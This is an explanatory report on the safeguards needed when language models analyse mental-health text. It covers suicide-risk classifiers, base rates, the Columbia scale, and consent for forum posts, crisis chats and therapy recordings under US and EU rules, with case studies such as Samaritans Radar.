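# Safeguards for language models that analyse mental-health text: consent, datasheets and review before deployment

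## Systems that analyse mental-health text and the people they affect

Mental-health text is writing or transcribed speech in which people disclose their mental state or clinicians record it, such as depression forum posts, therapy transcripts, crisis-line chats and psychiatrists' notes. Researchers and companies apply language models to all of these. A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of writing and can sort, score or produce text. Much of the work is distress detection, using a model to decide whether a text shows suicidal thinking, self-harm or another mental-health problem.

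Crisis services want these models because they have too few people to answer messages. In 2020 the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline responded to roughly 30% of incoming chats and 56% of incoming texts, according to figures quoted in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023). Many platforms also answer in order of arrival, so a message from someone in immediate danger can wait behind a routine one. Software that reads the whole queue could help staff reach urgent messages sooner. But it has to be trained on text that people wrote in distress, usually for another purpose, and it will misjudge some of the people it scores. Most safeguards in this field address one of those two problems.

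### What the systems do

Arnaout, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health*, divide the tools into those for assessment, intervention and information synthesis. The group, made up of computer scientists and clinical psychologists, also surveyed 135 papers in the field.

Assessment tools infer a person's psychological state from language. Steffen Eberhardt and colleagues, for example, built a rating scale for therapy sessions. They had a language model read automatic transcripts of 1,131 sessions with 155 patients and score, from 0 to 100, items such as how motivated the patient seemed. They then averaged the items to measure engagement. This average correlated moderately with measures expected to be related to engagement, such as effort between sessions, and patients with higher scores improved more afterwards. It is not yet known whether the scale works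 equally well for other populations and languages.

Intervention tools deliver help or support it. Mental Health America, a US non-profit, hosts a tool that helps visitors rewrite a negative thought in a more balanced way, a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy. Its developers collected 600 rewrites and had mental-health practitioners annotate them. They then ran a field study with 15,531 visitors, most of whom reported less negative emotion. The tool worked less well for 13- to 17-year-olds until the team made its suggestions simpler and more casual. More than 160,000 people have used it.

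Information synthesis tools condense material for clinicians or researchers. Song and colleagues (2024) built one that turns a long series of a person's social media posts into two summaries: a first-person digest of what the person described, and a third-person clinical account of symptoms, relationships and turning points. Clinical experts rated the summaries for usefulness and accuracy, but nobody tested the tool in a clinic. A fluent summary that omits a safety-critical detail may mislead a clinician more than no summary would.

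Arnaout and colleagues list suicide-risk classification under assessment and a risk-flagging dashboard for clinicians under information synthesis, but the same model could be used for both, so the boundary between these categories is loose. Safety depends on what someone does with the model's score.

### How a model grades a message

A trained classifier learns to sort texts into categories from examples that people have already labelled by category. Crisis Message Detector-1, which Swaminathan and colleagues built for a US telehealth provider, first filters out messages that contain nothing from a list of crisis phrases. A simple statistical formula then estimates the probability that each remaining message signals a crisis, and any message above 1% goes to a crisis specialist. The formula was trained on only 721 labelled messages.

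Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on general text and trains it further on a smaller, specialised set. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023), from the University of Utah, is the nearest published example to a counselling charity's needs. The researchers used chats from SafeUT, a regional crisis app. They trained a general model, RoBERTa, on almost 2.5 million SafeUT messages so that it learned how people write in such chats. They then used 5,992 chats that counsellors had graded for risk to train and test a classifier built on that model.

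A prompted language model gets no extra training and instead responds to an instruction written in ordinary words. The prompts in *Beyond the Flag* (2026) illustrate how much depends on the wording. One version adds a rule to the grading rubric that the model should choose the higher of two adjacent levels when both seem to fit. Another directs attention to urgency, hints about timing and protective factors such as support from friends. A third has the model work through several questions before grading, starting with whether the author is in trouble or is worried about somebody else.

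*A Survey of Large Language Models in Psychotherapy* (Na, Hua and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 assessment studies with the technique that performed best in each. Fine-tuning performed best in six, and some form of prompting in the other 22. These counts don't show which approach is better, because many of the studies tried only one, and the models are mostly from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. Prompting removes the need for a large labelled training set, which reduces the privacy problem, but the messages still have to be sent to the model, and someone still needs labelled examples to check its answers.

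A detector's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it doesn't flag. The Utah model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 93%, so it missed 38 out of 100 chats that counsellors had graded as higher risk and wrongly flagged seven out of 100 lower-risk chats. A plainer model that only weighted words and word pairs caught 40 out of 100 higher-risk chats and wrongly flagged two out of 100 lower-risk ones. Lowering the threshold for flagging a chat reduces the number of missed cases but increases the number of false alarms.

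The third number belongs to the population. The base rate is the share of people or messages that truly have the condition someone is looking for, and it varies enormously between settings:

| Setting | What the figure counts | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| SafeUT crisis chats, 2020–21 | chats that counsellors graded above low risk | 14.7% |
| Telehealth messages, October 2022 | messages that were true crises | 0.55% |
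| ChatGPT, 2025 | weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% |

The ChatGPT rows are initial estimates from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The rows count different things, so only the rough scale of the gaps is meaningful. Training sets can hide these gaps. Just under a third of the 721 messages used to train Crisis Message Detector-1 were true crises, because the team oversampled messages from the days before a known emergency. The same detector has a lower positive predictive value (the share of flagged cases that are true cases) when the condition is rarer.

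### The Columbia scale

Many of these projects borrow their labels from the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a clinical scale that grades suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Three US universities developed it for a 2007 study of adolescents with depression, and in 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration declared it the standard for measuring suicidal thoughts and behaviour in clinical trials. The scale consists of plain questions about suicidal thoughts, preparations and past attempts. Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool* describes a short form that people with no mental-health training can use. They ask two to six questions, depending on the answers.

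The part that matters most for language models is a ladder of five kinds of suicidal thought:

1. a wish to be dead
2. active thoughts of suicide that are not specific
3. thoughts that include a method
4. thoughts with some intention of acting
5. a specific plan, with intent

Other parts of the scale grade how intense the thoughts are, what the person has done, and how medically serious any attempt was. Researchers often combine the severity levels into fewer categories. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), for example, helpline operators marked each of the five items as present or absent. The researchers then labelled a call "at-risk" if either of the two least severe items was present and "high risk" if any of the three most severe was.

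The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) is an interview, but for *Evaluating Reasoning LLMs for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2025), psychologists and trained assessors read 1,200 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a public Reddit forum, and graded each from 0 to 6. Each grade reflects what a careful reader inferred, which may differ from what the person who wrote the post would have said if asked.

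### Where the text comes from

Most of the mental-health text these systems analyse comes from public forums. Gong, Dai and colleagues catalogued 229 datasets from 2001 to 2025 in *A Survey on Mental Health Datasets and Resources* and found that social media text dominated for most conditions. Posts are plentiful and cheap to collect. One Reddit collection on stress and anxiety holds more than 190,000 posts and comments. But people choose what to disclose, and researchers usually have only the author's word for a diagnosis.

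Clinical notes give firmer evidence of diagnosis, but the person they describe did not write them and may never have read them. Recorded therapy, such as the 1,131 sessions above, captures both sides of a conversation and often includes details about people who were not in the room. Crisis-line chats are convenient for training classifiers because counsellors have often labelled them already. Crisis Text Line, a US charity, trained its ranking model on conversations that its volunteers had tagged "Suicide" in a survey after each chat.

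Chatbot logs are the newest source of mental-health text and by far the largest. OpenAI already uses real conversations to measure how often users show signs of distress. In 2025 it estimated the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that share still held for the more than 900 million weekly users reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it would amount to about 1.35 million people a week.

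Synthetic dialogues do not directly use text written by real people. Na and colleagues describe a study in which one copy of ChatGPT played a psychiatrist and another played a patient with symptoms, a manner of speaking and some resistance to treatment. It is still unclear how closely these simulated patients resemble real ones. This was one of the main open problems for the researchers who met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in 2025. Atzil-Slonim, Gurevych and colleagues edited the report of that meeting, *Natural Language Processing for Mental Health*.

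### Who the systems affect

The first people affected are the authors, whose words are in the data. Most get nothing back from a dataset, and few know they are in one. At the Dagstuhl meeting, Munmun De Choudhury, who studies social media and mental health, spoke of the "invisible labor" people contribute when AI systems use their data.

Annotators read the material so that a model can learn from it. For the Reddit study, they read 1,200 posts from a suicide forum. In Utah, four reviewers went back through every test chat the model had got wrong, looking for suicidal thoughts, self-harm and abuse.

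The people a finished model flags are usually not the people whose text trained it. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* recounts an evening in December 2017 when a texter's first message described an attempt already under way. The algorithm put the message at the top of the queue, a counsellor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services found the texter within the hour. Developers build these systems with such cases in mind, but the same process can also send emergency services to someone who was never in danger.

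Clinicians and counsellors have to work with the output. SafeUT's counsellors often handle several chats at once, so a ranking may ease their workload, but Arnaout and colleagues warn that such tools can also lead to over-reliance and erode skills. Relatives and friends appear in the text without having agreed to it, and may be contacted after a flag. ChatGPT now lets users name someone it can contact if they are in distress, though setting this up may be hard for a person in crisis, as Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*.

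US research ethics describes what researchers owe these people using three standard principles from the Belmont Report, which a national commission issued in 1979 and the US health department keeps online as *Read the Belmont Report*. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions and protecting those whose capacity to decide is reduced. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximising possible benefits and minimising possible harms. Justice means sharing the benefits and burdens of research fairly, without placing the burdens on whoever is easiest to recruit.

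From these the commission derived informed consent, the weighing of risks against benefits, and the fair selection of subjects. It noted that research can also pose risks to subjects' families, which covers the relatives. These requirements fit the people flagged later less well, because the commission separated research, which aims at general knowledge, from practice, which aims to help a particular person. A crisis line running a finished model can plausibly say that it is engaged in practice.

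### A worked example

Suppose a university team and a text-based counselling charity want a model that ranks incoming conversations by suicide risk, so that counsellors reach the most urgent ones first. They plan to train it on 20,000 public forum posts and 3,000 of the charity's past counselling chats. The counsellors graded each chat for risk when it ended. The posts are ungraded, so annotators will have to grade them using the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS). Similar partnerships exist. *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale* (Liu, Peach and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of conversations from the UK text line Shout by a team from Imperial College London and the charity that runs Shout.

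If the charity's callers resemble SafeUT's, only about 440 of the 3,000 chats will be higher risk, which is the main reason the team also wants the forum posts. With a fixed number of counsellors on shift, every conversation that the ranking moves up the queue makes others wait longer.

Later a company asks to run the model on its general chat product, where people mostly want recipes or help with a spreadsheet. The model would be the same, but the users, the base rate and whether anyone is waiting to reply would differ.

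The safeguards reach the project in roughly this order:

1. Before collecting anything, the team has to settle whether the authors have given informed consent, a free agreement to a stated use by someone who knows what that use involves. Training a model on posts and chats is secondary use, meaning use for a purpose other than the one people wrote them for.
2. Next comes de-identification, which removes or changes details so that a text no longer points to its author. Its purpose is to prevent re-identification, the linking of a text back to a named person.
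3. The team writes a datasheet, a structured record of why and how it made the dataset, what the data contain and how others may use them. Anyone who wants a copy signs a data use agreement, a contract limiting what they may do with it.
4. Annotators label the posts, and the team works out whether their grades and the counsellors' grades mean the same thing.
5. With a model in hand, the team counts missed cases and false alarms and checks whether they fall more heavily on some groups than on others.
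6. An ethics review board, the committee that approves or refuses research involving people (in the United States, an institutional review board or IRB), should have seen the research plan at the outset. Before the charity switches the model on, the project also needs a risk review, a structured examination of possible harms that can end in a refusal. The company's request calls for a new one.
7. Once the model flags a conversation, escalation passes it to a person or service able to act. At the charity that is a counsellor already on shift. The company would have to find someone.

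## Consent and publicly posted messages

The people who wrote the 20,000 forum posts in the worked example were addressing other forum users. Nobody has asked them whether a university may train a model on their words, and most researchers who use such posts never ask. Research rules usually allow this, mainly because of how they define a research subject.

### Why the US rules rarely require consent

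The Common Rule is the US regulation on research with people. It covers research that most federal agencies fund, and many universities apply it to everything they do. It protects "human subjects", so a researcher who wants to use forum posts works through roughly these steps:

1. Is the author a human subject? Since a revision in 2018, a human subject has been a living individual about whom a researcher does one of two things. The first is to obtain information through intervention or interaction with the person. The second is to obtain, use, study, analyse or generate "identifiable private information". Copying posts involves no interaction. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording, or gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it to stay out of public view, as with a medical record. Many review boards conclude that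 an open forum post is neither, and then the rule doesn't apply at all.
2. If the author is a subject, does an exemption apply? One exemption covers secondary research on identifiable information that is publicly available. Another applies when researchers record the information in a form that doesn't readily reveal who the subjects are, never contact them and don't try to re-identify them. Neither requires informed consent.
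3. If no exemption applies, can the board waive consent? It can if the research poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and meets a few further conditions, including that the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.

Few studies of public posts reach the third step. Ajmani, Chancellor and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Ethics Disclosures in Predictive Mental Health Research*, note that boards in the US and many other countries usually regard later analysis of public posts as outside their scope. Researchers disagree about this. Benton, Coppersmith and Dredze (2017), in *Ethical Research Protocols for Social Media Health Research*, report that one anonymous reviewer of their paper thought data containing account names might not qualify for an exemption, while another held that health research on public posts involved no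 human subjects.

The disagreement affects whether anyone reviews a project. A board still confirms that exempt research is exempt, but research without human subjects goes to no board. If a researcher decides alone that a project has no human subjects, no one checks that decision.

The 2018 revision of the US Common Rule added the word "generates" to its definition of a human subject, which could matter a lot for distress detection. A post may be public, but a suicide-risk grade attached to a username is new information that the person who wrote the post never published. If such a grade counts as generated private information, the definition would cover many projects that boards now do not review.

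These requirements do not bind a company that funds its own work. Internet platforms that scan posts for suicide risk generally fall outside both medical privacy law and the rules on human subjects, according to *AI in Medicine* (2018), from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center.

### The European exception for public data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits the processing of health data unless an exception applies, whether or not the work counts as research. One exception is for data that a person has "manifestly made public", but it is narrower than it sounds and may not cover a post in which someone names their own diagnosis on an open forum.

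The GDPR's exception for health data that people have made public covers only what they publish about themselves, so it doesn't cover a post about a sister's overdose. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that users must also have explicitly chosen, with full knowledge, to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of people. A default setting is weak evidence of that choice. The exception lifts only the special ban on processing health data, so the researcher still needs an ordinary legal basis and must usually inform people, unless doing so would take disproportionate effort.

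The same court held in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact gets the same protection as the fact itself. If a model estimates suicide risk from posts about work and sleep, the estimate is health data, and the author has not made it public. SCL's *Algorithms, Social Media and Mental Health*, a legal commentary, calls this "second-order processing" and describes significant legal and ethical concerns about it. European researchers can often rely more safely on a separate exception for scientific research, which requires safeguards.

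### The arguments for and against

The most common argument for going ahead without consent is scale. Benton and colleagues support consent "when possible" but accept that it isn't feasible to get it from each of millions of people. People also rarely opt in when asked. When Hudson and Bruckman invited chatroom users to opt in to a study in the early 2000s, four out of 766 did. A dataset of the few who consent might not represent the rest.

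Another argument is that researchers who only read posts don't disturb anyone. Ford, Shepherd and colleagues (2021) point out in *Toward an Ethical Framework for the Text Mining of Social Media*, a review of 47 articles and reports, that public posts can also include people who rarely join studies. The potential benefit is large. Suicide killed more than 40,000 people a year in the United States when Benton and colleagues wrote, and they counted too little research as a harm in its own right. Prothro (2025), in *Social Media Suicide Watch*, supports better monitoring by citing the death of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who had been viewing self-harm content online.

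The first argument against treating public posts as consent is that the people who wrote them may not have expected them to be public. Ford and colleagues found strong evidence that many users don't understand their privacy settings, though they also found commentators who treat posting on an open forum as consent. Accepting a site's terms and conditions doesn't establish informed consent either, since hardly anyone reads them. *Contextual Consent* (Norval and Henderson, 2017) concludes that health research on social media often fails to meet the conditions of informed consent.

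Because depression is stigmatised, being exposed as having it can damage a person's job or family life. Public data can cause this harm too. In 2016, Danish researchers released data on 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including usernames and sexual preferences, without trying to anonymise it.

Inference is as serious a problem in ethics as it is in law. Someone who complains of sleeping badly has disclosed only bad sleep, but a model may use that to estimate their probability of suicide. It can do the same to people who were never in the study. The University of Bristol's *The Data Hazards of mental health prediction*, in which researchers assess their own project, lists this among the dangers because those people will not have consented either. Even if all 20,000 people who wrote the messages gave full consent, it would not cover the people the model later scores.

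Chancellor, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy of Ethical Tensions in Inferring Mental Health States*, sort the ethical problems into three areas. The first is the gap in ethics committees' oversight of social media research. The second is validity, or whether the data and models measure what researchers think they measure. The third is what the research means for the people with a stake in it, including authors, clinicians and platforms. Consent belongs mostly to the first area but depends on the other two, because people can't make an informed choice about a prediction without knowing how accurate it is and who will use it.

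Researchers often can't get individual permission to use publicly posted messages, but on balance this doesn't justify keeping the work quiet, since telling people in public takes very little effort. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024), a proposed policy for computing conferences, would make consent the default and have researchers document any waiver.

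### Would asking be coercive?

Asking people for consent to use their posts is not literally coercive, although some researchers who build suicide detectors from tweets give as another reason for not asking that the request might be. The Belmont Report defines coercion as an overt threat of harm made to get compliance. A message asking to use a post contains no threat, and the recipient can ignore it. If the request were coercive, every hospital study that invites suicidal patients to take part would be coercive too.

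A better argument against contacting people for consent is that it can be intrusive. They learn from a stranger that someone has found their post and classified it as suicidal, and the message may arrive on a very bad night. There is little evidence on how often this upsets people. The closest study in the review by Ford and colleagues interviewed 132 young Facebook users, with an average age of 18, about researchers identifying them through their public profiles. Most viewed it positively, but they were willing to be interviewed, and a message about a suicidal post is much more delicate.

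The argument that asking for consent is intrusive rules out only unsolicited private messages. Researchers can still post a notice on the forum with the moderators' agreement, or invite people to donate their data, as OurDataHelps does for mental-health research. Researchers who do neither need a different reason for not seeking consent.

### What authors say when researchers ask them

Jude Mikal and colleagues ran focus groups with 26 US Twitter users, some of them with depression, about using tweets to monitor depression across a population. Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users about research on tweets in general. The table lists their results alongside those of the three other studies of users' views that Ford and colleagues reviewed.

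| People asked | Number | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| US Twitter users, with and without depression (Mikal and colleagues) | 26 | Fairly positive about monitoring, provided the data are aggregated |
| Users of a UK diabetes forum | 26 | Accepted aggregated use, disagreed about use of individual posts |
| Australian pupils aged 13–14 | 48 | Open to research with appropriate consent and confidentiality |
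| US Facebook users, average age 18 | 132 | Mostly positive; the uneasy ones were often confused about their privacy settings |
| Twitter users (Fiesler and Proferes) | 268 | Most didn't know researchers used tweets, and most thought researchers should not do so without consent |

The favourable answers in Mikal's groups were based partly on misunderstandings. Participants underestimated how long tweets last, how widely they spread and what software can extract from them. One man wasn't worried about old tweets because he thought Twitter wouldn't let anyone scroll back that far. Another participant knew his tweets were public but didn't expect an audience because "it's not like Beyoncé tweeting is the same as me tweeting". People who approve of a use they have misunderstood have not given informed consent to it.

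Fiesler and Proferes found that opinions depended heavily on context, including who was doing the research and what it was about, which helps to explain why the studies seem to disagree. *Automating dynamic consent decisions for the processing of social media data* (2019) summarises the literature as showing general disapproval of research without consent, but also cites a review by Mikal's group that called the findings "equivocal". People tend to approve when asked about statistics for a whole population and to disapprove when asked about taking someone's tweets without permission.

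Distress detection involves both pooled and individual analysis. Researchers train the model on thousands of pooled posts, which resembles the use that people accepted, but the finished model grades individuals, which the people in Mikal's groups did not endorse. The British Psychological Society describes a survey from late 2019 in which people could see the value of algorithms that detect mental illness from posts but did not trust the platforms with their personal information.

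These samples are small, and all the studies predate ChatGPT, so they don't show how people would feel today about their posts being used to train a language model.

### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, the UK charity best known for its crisis phone line, put the "public means permitted" argument into practice when it launched an app called Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014. Subscribers connected their Twitter accounts, and the app scanned the tweets of everyone they followed for phrases such as "hate myself" and "tired of being alone". When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet with advice on how to respond.

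The app read only public tweets. Its subscribers had agreed to use it, but the people whose tweets it scanned had not consented and were not notified. Many of the strongest objections came from Twitter users with mental-health problems, who said they would now have to watch what they wrote in a place where they had found support. Others pointed out that a stalker or abusive ex-partner could subscribe and receive an alert whenever the target was at a low point. Phrase matching would also flag jokes and song lyrics.

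Samaritans at first defended the app by arguing that the tweets were public. It then let people ask to be removed, but to do so they had to contact the charity about an app they might never have heard of. It suspended the app on 7 November, nine days after its launch, and closed it permanently in March 2015.

A critic in the British Psychological Society's article argues that programmes like Radar "comfort onlookers who are worried about someone" more than they help the person in difficulty. Consent would not have resolved this criticism of the design. But if Samaritans had asked the people it planned to scan, it would probably have heard the concern about stalkers before launch. The tweets were as public as the posts in any academic dataset, but the app differed by singling people out and passing the result to someone they had not chosen.

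### How researchers justified themselves in 2026

Ahmed, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit*, collected 8,579,850 posts and comments from 12,753 people to predict which of them would eventually post in a mental-health forum, using only what they had done before. About half of the people came from ordinary communities such as r/Cooking and r/travel. The best model used both wording and activity, such as how much someone posted and in how many communities. Given two users, it correctly ranked who would reach a mental-health forum first about 82% of the time.

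The team sought no ethics approval, reasoning that the posts were public and pseudonymous, that the researchers had no contact with anyone, and that University of Strathclyde guidance did not require formal review for such research. Reading public posts can still be intrusive. For *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025), another Reddit study, researchers manually reviewed the posting histories of 150 people who had disclosed suicidal thoughts on r/SuicideWatch.

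Having no contact with users addresses only half of the Common Rule's definition of a human subject. The rule doesn't bind a Scottish university, but the ethical problem lies in the other half, which covers private information about identifiable people. Ahmed and colleagues also describe their work as aggregate, with no individual-level predictions about real users. They do report only aggregate results and quote no posts. But the model calculates a risk score for each person, and they suggest that a future monitoring system, with safeguards and clinical oversight, could use such scores to "identify high-priority users". Scoring public posts can still involve private information, since someone who has posted only about recipes has made nothing public about their mental health.

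Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, studied 1,628 posts about young people's use of AI companions from parenting and teenager forums. Some of the posts mention suicidal thoughts. Their review board approved the study. They explain that seeking consent was not practicable at this scale and would have meant contacting people, many of them minors, about sensitive disclosures. The first reason is fairly weak, because a small team could work through 1,628 posts in a few weeks. The second is much stronger. It is the argument that contact would be intrusive, though they do not call it coercive.

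They also paraphrased every excerpt and withheld the text and labels, because a labelled collection would make it easier to profile individual teenagers. But they plan to release the post IDs so that other researchers can rebuild the collection, and anyone who does so will have the original posts.

Two other studies fall between these. *Understanding who uses Reddit* (2021), a study of people reporting a bipolar diagnosis, went through an ethics committee at Lancaster University and treated the waiver of consent as acceptable only if researchers protect users' anonymity. Baes, Kang and colleagues (2026) state in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* that they could not seek individual consent, but they obtained committee approval and release the Reddit text only on application. None of the four teams asked the people who wrote the posts for consent. The most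 important difference here is that three of them gave someone outside the team the chance to object.

### The 2017 protections and the 20,000 posts

Baes and colleagues took their safeguards from Benton and colleagues, whose 2017 protocol is still a common reference in the field. Benton and colleagues describe themselves as practitioners rather than ethicists and offer options that depend on the level of risk. Most of these options carry over easily to the project with the counselling charity.

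The team should go to a review board even if an exemption looks certain. Benton and colleagues warn that work that starts with public posts and moves on to interacting with users may not qualify for an exemption, and this team intends to use its model on people in crisis.

Where consent isn't feasible, the protocol suggests a public statement of what researchers collect, how they protect it and what they will do with it, and a way for people to opt out by giving their account name. The team could publish this on the university's website and, if the moderators agree, on the forum. The opt-out period should end before training starts, because deleting a post from the dataset doesn't remove its effect on a finished model. The team also needs to protect the opt-out list, since it names accounts that have posted about suicide. An opt-out is a much weaker safeguard than consent because some people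 who posted left the forum years ago and will never see the notice.

Ford and colleagues note that users who delete a post may be withdrawing any permission the post implied. They report advice to check before publication that quoted posts still exist. The team can check all 20,000 posts shortly before training and remove any that no longer exist.

Benton and colleagues treat labels as sensitive even when the text is public. Once annotators have graded each post on the Columbia scale, the team has a list of strangers ranked by apparent suicide risk. Under the protocol, the team stores the grades and the posts separately, links them only by a random ID and restricts who can open either file. The team should remove usernames unless the analysis needs them. Publications should paraphrase posts or use invented examples, because readers can often find the author of an exact quotation with a search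 engine. Any other group that receives the data should accept the same conditions.

The warning about linking datasets matters more here than in most projects, because the team will also hold 3,000 of the charity's chats. Some people have probably used both the forum and the charity, and a distinctive story could link their posts to their chats. Nobody should look for such matches, even to remove duplicates, unless the review board has agreed to a method.

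Ford and colleagues found some consensus that researchers should get consent from vulnerable groups, including children, but this is harder with teenagers on forums because users rarely state their age. The team can drop posts by users who say they are under 18, but it will miss those who don't. Dropping these posts also means the model will learn less about how teenagers write, which could make it worse at recognising a teenager who texts the charity.

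Finally, a company may later want the model for its chat product. Ford and colleagues recommend that such research serve public benefit rather than private gain, and the opt-out notice will have described use by a counselling charity. People who read the notice and did not opt out accepted, at most, that use. Before the company gets the model, the team should publish a new notice, allow a new opt-out period, and retrain the model without the posts of anyone who objects.

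## Consent for therapy sessions, crisis lines and chat logs

The 3,000 counselling chats in the worked example need stricter treatment than the forum posts, because each texter was writing to one counsellor and had no reason to expect other readers. Perez Vallejos, Koene and colleagues (2017), in *Accessing Online Data for Youth Mental Health Research*, followed this distinction when planning a study of Kooth, a UK online counselling service for young people. Kooth offers private conversations with a counsellor and an open forum where users support each other. The researchers planned to study only forum posts that a filter or moderator had blocked. Researchers who want to use the private conversations normally need the users' consent.

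### What people need to know before they agree

Consent covers only the uses that someone has explained. For confidential text, that means telling people at least:

1. What the text is for. Helping the person who wrote it, training new counsellors and building a model are separate purposes, and agreeing to one doesn't imply agreeing to the others.
2. Who will read it, including any annotators and engineers.
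3. Whether anyone will train a model on it, and what that model will do to other people.
4. Who else will receive the text or the model.
5. How to withdraw, and what withdrawal can't undo.

Much of this list matches a 2023 settlement between the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the online counselling company BetterHelp. The FTC's *Decision and Order* requires BetterHelp to tell people, separately from its privacy policy and terms of service, what information it collects, for which specific purposes, who receives it, how to withdraw consent and what limits apply to withdrawal. The order doesn't cover model training because the case was about advertising. Some newer laws address AI directly, such as the Illinois law that requires a therapist to get written consent before using AI on a recorded session.

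Perez Vallejos and colleagues recommend treating consent as a process rather than a single signature. They cite SharpTalk, an online support group that researchers ran for 77 people aged 16 to 25 who self-harmed. Participants could agree separately to registering, taking part and letting the researchers quote them.

### Why withdrawal is hard after training

Removing a chat from a trained model is much harder than deleting it from a folder. During training, software repeatedly makes small changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The changes caused by one chat mix with those caused by thousands of others, so an engineer cannot find and delete that chat's changes separately.

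The reliable remedy is to retrain the model from a version that was not trained on the chat. The university team could do this in hours, since its classifier is small. A company that has trained a large general model on chat logs would have to repeat a very expensive process and is unlikely to do so for one person. Researchers are developing "machine unlearning" methods meant to remove the influence of particular examples without full retraining, but it is hard to verify that none of that influence remains.

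Withdrawing consent also conflicts with de-identification. If the charity destroys every link between a chat and a phone number, it can't find the chat when the texter asks for its deletion. If it keeps the link, someone could steal or misuse it. A reasonable compromise is for the charity to keep the link and never give it to the university.

### The European rule on health data

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of health data, with ten exceptions. Therapy transcripts and crisis chats are health data, and the exception for data that people have made public doesn't cover private conversations. Two of the other exceptions matter most here.

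The first is explicit consent. The person must expressly agree to one or more specified purposes, so continuing a chat after receiving a link to the terms is very unlikely to count. Consent must also be freely given. People can withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing, though it doesn't make earlier processing unlawful.

The research exception covers processing that is necessary for scientific research and has a basis in EU or national law. That law must be proportionate and include specific measures to protect people's rights. Researchers can therefore sometimes use health data without consent, depending on the country. They can also refuse a request to erase data if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.

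The research exception could cover the charity's development of the model, but probably not running it on live conversations, because that is a service rather than research. Explicit consent gives texters more control because they can stop the use of their data, and the team should prefer it where the team can contact people safely.

### How a German clinic set up its collection

Mayer, Warikoo and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR compliant collection of Therapist-Patient-Dialogues*, describe how the psychiatry department at University Hospital Frankfurt arranged to record therapy sessions and share data with computer scientists in Darmstadt. They wanted to find out whether the way patients speak is related to clinical conditions, in particular suicide risk. The procedure had eight main parts:

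1. The two universities signed a cooperation contract.
2. The hospital team applied to the medical ethics committee with a study protocol, an information sheet, a consent form and a description of technical safeguards. The team argued that the study posed no noteworthy risk because it would not change anyone's treatment.
3. Patients received the information sheet, written in everyday language. It explained the purpose, how to withdraw data, and their rights to see, correct and delete it.
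4. A second ethics committee, at the computer scientists' university, reviewed the use of AI on data from vulnerable people. The team had to explain that no model would influence treatment and that the software was not a medical device under EU law. Clinical use would need new approval.
5. The hospital's data protection officer had to approve the handling of the data at every step, from recording to deletion. Ethics approval did not replace this check.
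6. Staff had to help remove names and addresses from the recordings, since automatic tools make mistakes and mostly work on text. Because a voice can itself identify someone, the hospital could not share the raw audio and planned to send encrypted acoustic measurements instead.
7. Someone had to transcribe the sessions. Most transcription software runs in the cloud, and the team regarded uploading speech to an outside cloud as a breach of the GDPR. That is stricter than the regulation, which allows outside processors under a suitable contract. Manual transcription was more accurate but slow and costly.
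8. After the analysis, the computer scientists had to delete their copy. The hospital had to keep its data for ten years for legal reasons.

The information sheet did not mention suicide risk, because patients might have concluded that their therapist thought they were suicidal. That worry is understandable, but the omission is a serious weakness. Mayer and colleagues also explain that a signature permits only the purpose stated on the sheet, so patients who don't know that researchers will look for signs of suicide risk have not agreed to that search. The team could have given every patient the same sheet, explaining that the study looks at suicide risk in all sessions, whatever the diagnosis.

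The paper shows that a hospital can design a lawful way to share sessions, but it gives no figures for how many patients agreed, so it does not show whether patients would accept it.

### People who can't easily refuse

Someone who texts a crisis line during a suicidal crisis wants a reply and may accept any terms to get one. A long consent form could also put them off getting help. The solution is to ask for consent later, when getting help doesn't depend on the answer. Crisis lines sometimes act without consent to protect someone in immediate danger, for example by sending emergency services, but this doesn't justify using that person's words to build software for other people.

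Therapy patients may worry that refusing consent will disappoint their therapist or affect their care, even if the form says otherwise. It helps if someone else asks for consent and the therapist doesn't learn the answer, although a therapist will almost always know whether a session is being recorded.

For minors, Perez Vallejos and colleagues say that UK researchers need consent from both the young person and someone with a duty of care, such as a parent. This can work in a clinic but works badly for anonymous services, because asking a parent could reveal that their child has sought help. Leaving out all minors avoids that harm but weakens the model in the same way as dropping teenagers' forum posts.

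Texters also can't consent on behalf of the relatives and friends they mention, and contacting those people would breach the texter's confidentiality. The team can only remove identifying details and avoid analysing these people as if they were participants.

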